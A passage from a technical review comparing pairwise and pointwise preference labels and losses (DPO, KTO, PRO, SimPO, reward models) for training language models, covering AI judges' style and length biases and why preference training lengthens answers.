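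The two kinds of label may complement each other, since training the ratings model further on comparisons with the weighted loss raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7. The evidence is limited, because only the weighted loss produced an improvement, and the plain loss lowered the score slightly, to 92.7. The researchers reached their best score, 94.1, by extrapolation, which moves the model's weights further in the direction in which the comparisons had already changed them. Extrapolation adds no labels, so the extra 0.4 points are not evidence about format.

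In early experiments in the same project, pairs derived from ratings were a poor substitute for direct comparisons when training a Bradley-Terry model, although the paper gives no figures. However, ratings have a practical advantage when a developer wants to remove every training example below some level of quality. A reward model trained on ratings usually gives scores within the annotators' range of 0 to 4, and each score has a meaning, such as "mostly helpful" for 3, so the developer can set a threshold. The best Bradley-Terry model's rewards, which ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7 on RewardBench, don't allow this.

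### DPO, PPO and REINFORCE on the same dataset

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues next trained language models, again starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With DPO, they trained directly on the comparisons. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. Their version of REINFORCE sampled four responses to each prompt and measured each one's reward against the average of the other three.

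| Model | Preference labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None added | 55.7 | 38.1 | 1,729 |
| DPO, plain | Comparisons | 52.8 | 40.4 | 1,502 |
| DPO, weighted by strength | Comparisons with strength | 52.9 | 41.0 | 1,515 |
| PPO | Both, through the reward model | 58.6 | 43.8 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | Both, through the reward model | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |

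This doesn't show that ratings are better than comparisons, because the methods differed in more than data format. The reward model used for PPO and REINFORCE was trained on both formats, while DPO used only the comparisons. But reinforcement learning also trained on newly written responses, and DPO on a fixed set. The choice of algorithm alone made a 26-point difference on Arena-Hard between PPO and REINFORCE, which used the same reward model and prompts. A difference that large would hide an effect of format as small as the one among the reward models.

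Training on one overall preference did not always make answers longer. On a third test, MT-Bench, plain DPO's answers were 13% shorter than the starting model's, and REINFORCE's were 27% longer. Length alone does not explain REINFORCE's lead, because it also had the highest length-controlled score. The experiment did not test whether any of the models could still write a good short answer on request.

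### Comparisons with a price attached

Whitfill and Slocum collected CardinalPrefs, a set of price judgements, to record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Five labellers priced pairs drawn from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset, without paying any money. Naming a price reportedly took roughly 6% to 10% longer than making a plain choice. To put the labellers on one scale, the method divides each person's prices by the standard deviation of those prices.

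A variant of DPO then fits the difference between two implicit rewards to the adjusted price *w*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CDPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y')-\hat r(x,y)-w\big)^2\Big]$$

Z(x) cancels, as in ordinary DPO. Both methods use pairs, so comparing them tests only how much it helps to know the size of a preference.

In one small test, labellers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. They first compared and priced the three pairs of answers, then said which model they preferred overall. Each training method set only one number, the proportion in which to mix the two models. The cardinal version gave more weight to the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, which account for the whole difference. With three prompts, DPO roughly takes a majority vote and the cardinal version roughly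 adds up the prices. The test is therefore mainly evidence that people's overall choices follow the prices they have just stated, and it did not involve training a full network.

A simulation used a full network but no human labels. A reward model supplied the exact difference in reward for each pair, and the cardinal version achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO, which was given only the better response in each pair. This test favours the cardinal version because its labels contained no human error and the researchers scored both methods with the same reward that supplied the labels.

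The results with human prices and a full network are much weaker. On held-out pairs, Mistral-7B favoured the preferred response 51.1% of the time after DPO and 51.6% after the cardinal version, hardly better than guessing. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with higher prices, the cardinal version led by 56.7% to 52.8%. DPO led by 66.7% to 55.6% on matters of style. On Arena-Hard, the cardinal version won 5.9% of the time and DPO 3.8%. The paper describes this as almost 55% more wins, which is only about ten more wins on 500 questions. It reports no error bars for these results, and a gap of this size could easily be chance.

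### AI judges and superficial features

Language models now produce many preference labels, and researchers can cheaply have one model judge the same responses in both formats. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used both formats to test how easily style sways a judge. For pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a model rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its content. Four open models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, judged the pairs before and after this change. Their preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately.

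This may be partly because the scores were too coarse to change. When answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in direct comparisons only 2% to 7% of the time. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also tested the judges on pairs in which one answer followed the instructions and the other was assertive but broke them. The two larger judges still reliably gave the correct answers higher scores, while their direct comparisons became much less accurate, so coarseness does not fully explain the result. The "elaborate" rewrites used dense, academic language, so they test the effect of showy wording more than of length.

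Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better format depends on the answers. They measured how often AI judges agreed with people on 319 pairs in which one answer looks good but does not follow the instruction, and on 1,131 judgements of ordinary answers from MT-Bench:

| Judge | Misleading answers, scores | Misleading answers, comparisons | Ordinary answers, scores | Ordinary answers, comparisons |
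|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Scores did better than comparisons on misleading answers, by 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 with GPT-4o, so the weakness of comparisons may matter less with more capable judges. Comparisons did better on ordinary answers, though part of their lead may come from ties. The researchers used the judge's plain score for ordinary answers, so two good answers could easily receive the same one. For misleading answers, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, which makes ties rare.

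Jeong and colleagues also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong comparisons and found that 64 correctly described the flaws of the worse answer, even though the judge had chosen it. Having the judge analyse each answer alone before comparing them raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on misleading answers from 49% to 71%. Comparisons are sometimes harder to manipulate than scores, though. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, cites work in which comparisons resisted inserted adversarial phrases better than scores did.

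The strongest evidence in favour of comparisons comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026). GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses to Chatbot Arena prompts, both by scoring each response and by comparing the two directly. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when it compared them directly. Choosing by score achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, while choosing by comparison achieved 61%. GPT-5 could often detect differences that its scores didn't show. When a pair tied on scores but the reference labels favoured one response, its comparisons picked the one the labels favoured 78.5% of the time.

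Forced choices can also produce a preference between equally good responses. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times in each format. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10, yet the judges usually picked a winner, and 13.6% of their verdicts differed from their own majority verdict. This does not contradict Landesberg, because a forced choice can reveal a real difference in quality but will depend on chance or style when neither response is better.

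Finer scales preserve some of the information that coarse ratings lose. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that four judges' scores on a five-point scale conflicted with their own comparisons in 23% to 37% of pairs. A tie in only one format counted as a conflict. The range fell to between 15% and 29% with a 100-point scale and an average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. When they trained models with DPO on pairs selected with each kind of score, the finer scores raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.1% to 20.5% for one model and from 16.8% to 18.5% for another. These gains are about as large as the sampling error on 805 prompts.

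*Agreement between judges.* AI judges agree with each other more closely when they compare responses than when they score them. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how reliably a single judge could tell AI systems apart if it had unlimited questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a panel of six current judges, the estimate was between 0.80 and 0.93 with scores, depending on the set of questions, and 0.99 with comparisons. In the comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, an effect developers can correct for by asking in both orders. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that scores are also affected by order, in their case the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores.

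Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they may all favour the same superficial features. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge speech, found that judges shared a bias towards richer content when comparing two spoken responses, choosing the richer one 57% to 85% of the time. When they scored the responses separately, richer content had no consistent advantage, and one judge, Gemini 2.5, leaned towards the concise version. If text judges behave the same way, comparisons collected from them will favour detailed answers, even where the same judges would have scored the concise answers just as highly.

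## Experiments that ran pairwise and pointwise losses on the same data

People and AI judges often reach different verdicts when they compare responses than when they rate them individually, so a study that collects labels in a new format also changes what the model has to learn. Other researchers have kept the labels fixed and changed only the loss. A pairwise loss considers the two responses in each pair together, while a pointwise loss treats them as separate examples, the preferred one good and the rejected one bad.

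### Eight losses on the same pairs

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight direct losses, pairwise and pointwise, on the same data in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. For the chat experiments, they fine-tuned each model on example conversations and then trained it on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

DPO and three of the other losses depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) pushes the gap towards a fixed size. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) scores a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) uses the odds that the model writes the response rather than something else.

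The other four methods adjust each response's score separately. Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) uses the same odds as ORPO. NCA can train on ratings, but here it was trained only on which response was better. APO-Zero, a form of anchored preference optimisation, passes each log-ratio through a logistic curve that is flat at both ends. Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) gives each log-ratio its own target but also keeps the DPO term, so it is a hybrid, although the paper classifies it as pointwise.

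The researchers tried at least six values of beta for each loss, usually with several learning rates, and reported the best setting:

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval, 3B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Summaries, 3B | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 91.2 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 91.4 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 91.6 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
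| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 90.2 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 92.6 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 91.8 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 91.4 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 87.2 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates. The chat and summary models are from the Llama 3 family and the maths models from Qwen 2.5. For summaries, GPT-4o compared each model's output with a reference summary. The maths scores are the average share of correct answers on six tests.

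With Llama 3.1 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both chat tests, by an average of 4.9 points on Arena-Hard. The fine-tuned model started at 2.6 on Arena-Hard, and all the losses raised that score a great deal. On average, the pointwise losses gained about 72% as much as the pairwise losses.

The paper reports a permutation test with p = 0.014 for this result. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so 0.014, or one in 70, is the smallest value the test can give. The test therefore adds little to the observation that all four pairwise losses scored higher than the other four. Differences between individual losses are less certain. For example, DPO and APO-Zero differ by 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, and each score has a margin of error of almost 2 points.

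For the 3B chat model, the pairwise losses led by 1.4 points on Arena-Hard, where the best score was only 6.8, and by 0.5 points in length-controlled win rate (p = 0.057). Pairwise and pointwise losses tied on MT-Bench. On the easier task of summarising Reddit posts, all the losses except ASFT scored above 90%, and APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, scored highest.

Mistral 7B showed the same split between pairwise and pointwise losses as Llama 3.1 8B, but the choice of pairwise loss also mattered. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 22.3 and IPO scored 15.9, a wider gap than the one between IPO and the pointwise Cal-DPO, which scored 12.7.

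The maths results do not depend on an AI judge, because the answers can be checked. At 7B, the scores of the pairwise and pointwise losses overlap, with SimPO below both Cal-DPO and ASFT. At 14B, every pairwise loss is ahead of the pointwise losses, though Cal-DPO has the highest score of the eight on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems.

ORPO and ASFT offer a cleaner comparison than the group averages because they score responses the same way and differ only in whether the loss uses the gap between the two responses' scores. The researchers added two more matched pairs, using the scores from AlphaPO and f-DPO. On maths at 14B, the pairwise version led by 2.0 points with the odds-based score that ORPO and ASFT share, 2.4 with AlphaPO's score and 0.9 with f-DPO's. At 7B, the leads were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3.

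Every run in this study used both responses to every prompt, so the result is evidence about the losses. It does not show that unpaired labels are less useful than paired ones, because no run used unpaired labels. The study therefore did not test the main practical advantage of a pointwise loss, which is that it can learn from a response with no partner.

### Why pointwise losses might fall behind

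Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste part of a model's capacity on shifting the average score of each prompt. Suppose the preferred response has an implicit reward of 3 and the rejected one has 1, so they are already in the right order with a gap of 2. DPO pushes the first up and the second down with an equal strength of 0.12, so the average stays the same. A pointwise loss that applies −log σ to each response separately pushes the preferred one up with a strength of only 0.05 and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.73, so the average falls. If the rewards were 1 and −1, the gap would be the same, but the two pointwise pushes would be equal, at 0.27.

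In general, the pushes on the average add up to

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial \hat r_w}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial \hat r_l}=\sigma(\hat r_w)+\sigma(\hat r_l)-1$$

for this pointwise loss, which is zero only when the two rewards lie at equal distances on either side of zero. For any loss that depends only on the gap, the sum is always zero. A pairwise update can still move the average as a side effect, since the responses share the same network, but the loss gives no incentive to do so.

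If capacity is the problem, the losses should differ most in performance on tasks of medium difficulty. On an easy task, the model can adjust the averages and still rank the responses correctly, so the losses perform alike. They also perform alike on a very hard task because, according to the paper, the model lacks the capacity even to adjust the averages.

The researchers tested this account with an artificial task. Each of the 2,000 prompts was a number, and two more numbers represented the quality of its two responses. In one version, they added a bias of 0.9 to both quality numbers for about half of the prompts, which left the order within each pair unchanged. They then trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units, repeating each run 1,000 times. All the losses were equally accurate at every network size without the bias. When the bias was added, the losses were hard to distinguish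 with one hidden unit, the pairwise losses were more accurate with three, and the difference disappeared above four.

They also measured how much a model's scores vary between prompts rather than within them. In the artificial task, pointwise losses removed more of this variation than pairwise losses did. The same was true of the trained Llama 3.1 8B models, but the results for the 3B models were mixed.

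These tests support the account without settling it. The artificial network receives the quality of each response as an input, which makes its task very different from judging text. The measurements on real models show that pointwise training changes the averages, but not that this change causes the lower win rates. The idea of medium difficulty is also hard to test without a separate measure of difficulty, because one can call a task too easy or too hard after seeing that the losses tied. None of the eight losses has a learned baseline for each prompt. A more direct test would add one to a pointwise loss, as DRO does, and check whether the gap closes.

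The QRPO experiments come close to such a test, because QRPO's quantile rewards give every prompt a known baseline. Matrenok and colleagues trained QRPO and three pairwise methods in more than 200 settings each, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and QRPO had the best AlpacaEval scores. On LeetCode programming problems, its average pass rate was 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO and 22.3% for SimPO. Unlike DPO, QRPO used the size of each reward. That extra information alone does not explain its result, because REBEL, a pairwise method that fits the difference between two rewards, reached only 26.1%. A pointwise loss can evidently match or beat pairwise ones if it has a suitable baseline.

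Even a single baseline for a whole dataset may help a pointwise loss. Jung and colleagues found that a plain classifier loss did worse than DPO on paired data but improved markedly once they added BCO's reward shift. With the shift, it beat DPO in two of their experiments, one with a 1.6-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues and one with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback.

### KTO's results against DPO

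Two years before the eight-loss comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO, a pointwise loss, matched or exceeded DPO. They trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on a mixture of three datasets, splitting each pair into a desirable and an undesirable example for KTO. When they fine-tuned the models first, KTO and DPO performed about equally well. Without fine-tuning, KTO did better on the Llama models, significantly so at 7B and 30B. That comparison is less relevant to normal practice, because models trained with DPO without fine-tuning tended to give rambling answers and make up further turns of the conversation.

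A second experiment started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model and trained it once through UltraFeedback. The average in the table covers these four tests and two others:

| Training | GSM8K (school maths) | BBH (reasoning) | TydiQA (multilingual questions) | AlpacaEval, plain win rate | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
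| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO, logarithmic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 | 36.4 |

The run with one response per prompt kept either the preferred or the rejected response from each pair, so KTO had half as much text to learn from as DPO. KTO still did better than DPO on average, and almost as well as it did with all the data. In the last row, replacing KTO's flat-ended curve with −log σ, which is closer to the losses in ASFT and BCO, removed nearly all of its advantage over DPO. This suggests that pointwise training itself was not the reason for KTO's lead.

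The researchers repeated the test with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset with several responses to many prompts. When KTO was trained on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's own in 63.1% of cases. The figure was 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so KTO roughly equalled DPO with much less data but did not clearly beat it. Human judges found a larger difference between KTO on all the data and DPO, 72.9% against 62.1% over 214 prompts each.

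### Nearly the same loss, opposite results

KTO is not one of the eight losses in the later study, but APO-Zero is almost identical to one of its variants. If the reference point is zero and both kinds of example have equal weight, KTO's loss for a split pair is

$$1-\sigma(\hat r_w)+\sigma(\hat r_l)$$

which is APO-Zero's loss plus a constant. This variant had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than DPO in the KTO paper, 12.1% against 7.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the reverse with the same kind of base model and the same preference dataset: on Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. Neither the loss nor the data can explain much of this conflict.

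DPO's tuning is a more likely explanation. Ethayarajh and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 for both methods, along with DPO's default learning rate. The later study got its best DPO results with a beta of 0.005 on Mistral and 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B, which made the penalty for moving away from the reference model 20 to 33 times weaker. At 0.1, DPO had only raised the AlpacaEval score from 6.4% to 7.8%. Adjusting beta also raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43 points, far more than any difference between the tuned losses.

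Guo and colleagues provide a useful check, because they tried five values of beta, from 0.001 to 0.1, for DPO, KTO and NCA as well as for their own method, PRO. They too trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and reported the best results for each method:

| Method | Form of data | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench | ARC | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
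| DPO | Pairs | 18.4 | 5.5 | 61.8 | 19.2 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| KTO | Split pairs | 17.4 | 6.0 | 55.4 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 33.0 |
| NCA | Pairs | 17.2 | 6.0 | 58.6 | 26.4 | 42.4 | 32.1 |
| PRO | Pairs | 20.2 | 6.1 | 61.3 | 29.0 | 43.8 | 32.6 |
| PRO | Split pairs | 20.5 | 6.1 | 59.8 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 32.8 |

With a tuned beta, DPO's plain win rate on AlpacaEval was 19.8%, compared with 14.6% for KTO, which agrees with the eight-loss study. But KTO did better on MT-Bench and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, while DPO did better on science questions (ARC) and on resisting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Studies that use different tests can reach different conclusions about the same two losses.

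The two PRO models differ little, and neither is consistently ahead. Their losses come from the same derivation, one for pairs and one for single labels. At least for this method, splitting the pairs into single labeled responses hardly reduced performance.

Results on Anthropic's dialogues conflict as well. Jung and colleagues found that KTO gained only about half as much as DPO there, while Guo and colleagues found that it clearly beat DPO. The two studies used different models, judges and tuning. Jung and colleagues used the same settings for every method, although Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's.

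The KTO paper offers another explanation for its results, which is that KTO handles noisy and contradictory preferences better than DPO, while DPO handles clean ones better. This may be true, but it can't explain why experiments on UltraFeedback got opposite results.

### Many complaints and little praise

Real users may press thumbs down much more often than thumbs up, or the reverse. To imitate this, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples and gave the remaining ones more weight. A Llama-7B model trained on these data with KTO still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the pairs. However, DPO was a weak baseline at this size, because in an earlier experiment in the same paper, none of the preference methods had improved much on fine-tuning alone in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

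Guo and colleagues went further and discarded 99% of one kind of label from Anthropic's dialogues, again by splitting pairs. With 1% of the undesirable examples left, a 6.9-billion-parameter model won 48.9% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses after PRO and 48.3% after KTO. With 1% of the desirable examples left, the win rate fell to 5.6% after PRO and 22.6% after KTO, and both models produced repeated and meaningless text. Increasing beta tenfold or hundredfold did not solve the problem.

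PRO's win rate recovered when the researchers strengthened the part of its loss that keeps responses near their original probabilities. Raising that part's coefficient, α, from 2.5 to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%, slightly above the 53.4% reached with all the data. Pointwise training can evidently work with very few good examples, but not with settings chosen for balanced data. KTO's success with one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones therefore does not guarantee success with one for every hundred.

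When the researchers trained PRO on all four rated responses to each UltraFeedback prompt instead of two, its TruthfulQA score rose from 45.9 to 49.5 and its GPQA score from 30.8 to 32.8, while the other two scores hardly changed. The usual conversion to a single pair discards the extra responses.

### Labels that never came from a pair

Most of these experiments made their thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels by splitting comparisons. If an annotator slightly prefers the detailed bread answer, splitting the pair labels the concise one bad, even though the same annotator would have given it a thumbs up. This probably puts pointwise losses at a disadvantage. But splitting also gives every prompt exactly one good and one bad example, which removes the effects of easy prompts and lenient raters. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would have fewer good answers labeled bad but more distortion from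 easy prompts and lenient raters, and the experiments do not show which matters more.

When only one response per prompt is kept, the model trains on no pairs, but whether that response counts as desirable still depends on the one it was compared with. Like earlier work, *Humanline* (2025) splits pairs into single responses for KTO. It doubles KTO's batch size so that KTO and DPO take the same number of training steps.

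To imitate user feedback more closely, Jung and colleagues made three datasets from UltraFeedback, each containing one model's responses. They labeled a response thumbs up if its helpfulness score was 5 and thumbs down if it was lower. BCO trained successfully on all three. The labels do not compare two responses to the same prompt, so the experiment does not measure how well DPO would have done with the same annotation effort.

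Testing a program gives a pointwise label, pass or fail. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with a pairwise loss (DPO) and a pointwise loss (KTO) on the same pool of candidate programs. DPO needs a passing and a failing program for the same problem, while KTO can also use problems for which every candidate passed or every candidate failed. The two methods differed by at most 1.2 percentage points on each of seven scores, so the ability to use unpaired labels made little difference here.

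None of these experiments gives both methods the same labelling budget. KTO with one response per prompt comes closest, since it uses one label for every comparison that DPO uses, but someone had to compare the responses to produce that label. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) analyses how to divide a fixed budget between exact labels and comparisons. The best split depends on how much information a comparison adds relative to its cost, but this result comes from statistical theory rather than from training language models with DPO or KTO. *TaP* (2025) describes a system for generating preference data that uses comparisons despite their higher cost, on the grounds that they are the more precise kind of label.

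Bansal, Dang and Grover paid four times as much for GPT-3.5's comparisons as for its ratings of about 26,000 responses. The money they spent on comparisons could have bought ratings of roughly 104,000 responses. An equal-cost experiment would train DPO on the comparisons and a pointwise loss on the larger set of ratings, and would tune both.

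## Experiments on response length when one preference is trained

Training on one overall preference often makes a model's answers longer. Most experiments on this effect date from 2023 and 2024, used models of no more than 13 billion parameters, and measured the answers a model gives by default. They are therefore better evidence that a model's answers have become too long on average than that the model can no longer write a short answer on request.

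The extra length has several possible causes. Annotators and AI judges may prefer longer answers. The DPO loss may favour length because it sums log-probabilities over tokens. Optimisation may also turn a weak correlation between length and reward into a large increase in length.

### Annotators' preference for length

People tend to prefer longer answers, but only slightly. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured response lengths in two datasets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's dialogues, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

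Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, calculated how often always choosing the longer answer would predict the preferred one. This rule was correct for 55.7% of the human judgements in WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, and for 59.6% of pairs from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decided the winner. It was correct for 63.1% of pairs in RLCD, a dataset in which a model was told to write good and bad answers.

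The preference for longer answers also depends on what annotators judge. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, its scores correlated at about −0.3 with length, and PPO with this reward did not lengthen answers. A short refusal is often harmless. Bansal, Dang and Grover likewise found almost no difference in length between preferred and rejected responses, though all the responses in their data were short.

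Even a clear preference for long answers may not be a bias, because longer answers may contain more useful information. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that comparisons alone cannot determine whether such a preference is a bias. Their model gives each annotator a bias towards some attribute, such as length, and adds it to the reward of every response with that attribute. Raising the true reward of all long responses by some amount and lowering every annotator's bias by the same amount leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The data therefore show how annotators differ but not how much of their shared preference is justified, so the developer has to decide that.

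### AI judges' preference for length

AI judges seem to favour longer answers more than people do. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had the small model Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders. It tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The longer answers may have been better, so the researchers also compared AI judges' preferences with people's on Anthropic's dialogues.

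GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed with people much more often when people chose the longer answer than when they chose the shorter one. Saito and colleagues used this difference to measure verbosity bias, with a score of zero for a judge that agrees equally often in both cases. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

These scores probably overstate the bias, because each pair had only one human label and some labels must be mistakes. Suppose the longer answer really is better in 60% of pairs and people choose wrongly 30% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with people 78% of the time when they chose the longer answer but only 61% of the time when they chose the shorter one, a gap of 17 points without any bias in the judge. The gaps Saito and colleagues found are about twice as large or more.

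### How much of RLHF's gain is length

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three datasets, using a reward model fitted to each. They also trained models with DPO and with PPO on a reward that depended only on length. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers into 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each range. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the results with the starting model's answers:

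| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

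On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers. Length contributed less on Stack Exchange, possibly because the answers there were already close to the length limit.

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward models. This suggests that the learned models added little, but not that the judges chose answers by length alone. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of ordinary PPO's, and still won almost as often. Picking the longest of eight answers from the model before PPO gave an average of 141 tokens, but those answers did not win more than half the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

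The reward models favored length much more strongly than their training data did. Always choosing the longer answer matched only 55.7% of WebGPT's labels, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among eight answers to the same prompt. During training, the reward models had low confidence on most pairs. When their confidence was high, they mostly scored the longer answer higher, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Reward models may therefore rely on length, an easy pattern to learn, when quality is hard to learn.

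### How a weak correlation produces long answers

Park and colleagues found a similar effect in DPO. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on the dialogues and summaries described above. Although preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, the trained model's responses were about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of beta produced longer responses.

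The researchers then checked how closely the implicit reward followed response length. The two had little or no correlation on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward on the trained model's own answers. The model was now writing answers of lengths that were rare in the data, so the comparisons could not correct its errors there.

A small beta can greatly amplify a weak preference for length, as it does a 70–30 split between annotators. Suppose the reward rises by 0.1 for every 50 extra tokens. People would then choose the longer of two answers that differ by 50 tokens only 52.5% of the time. But with a beta of 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the longer answer's odds against the shorter one by 2.7. For an answer 500 tokens longer, the factor would be about 22,000 if the same trend held.

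### Whether the DPO loss itself favours length

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, the total rises by 2 for a 200-token answer and by 0.2 for a 20-token one. Training can therefore widen the gap between two responses most easily by changing the log-probability of the longer one. This would make answers longer if annotators preferred the longer response, but could make them shorter if they preferred the shorter one.

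Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the effect is lopsided. Making a long rejected answer less likely does not necessarily make the short preferred one more likely, so pairs with a short winner may do little to shorten answers. They support this by comparing how steeply the loss changes with the probability of each response:

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right|=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}$$

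Longer responses usually have much lower probabilities, so the loss is steeper for them when changes are measured in probability. But when changes are measured in log-probability, the slopes for the two responses in a pair are equal and opposite, whatever their lengths. The formula is therefore weak evidence for a built-in preference for length.

Their fix, LD-DPO, gives less weight to the tokens in the longer response that extend past the length of the shorter one. It made answers 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's while improving test scores. They also report that more capable models were less sensitive to length during DPO training.

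*SimPO's averaged reward.* Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the sum with an average:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. When they trained Mistral-7B with the sum instead, it wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. They also measured the correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability per token. It was 0.82 with the sum, 0.59 with DPO and 0.34 with SimPO.

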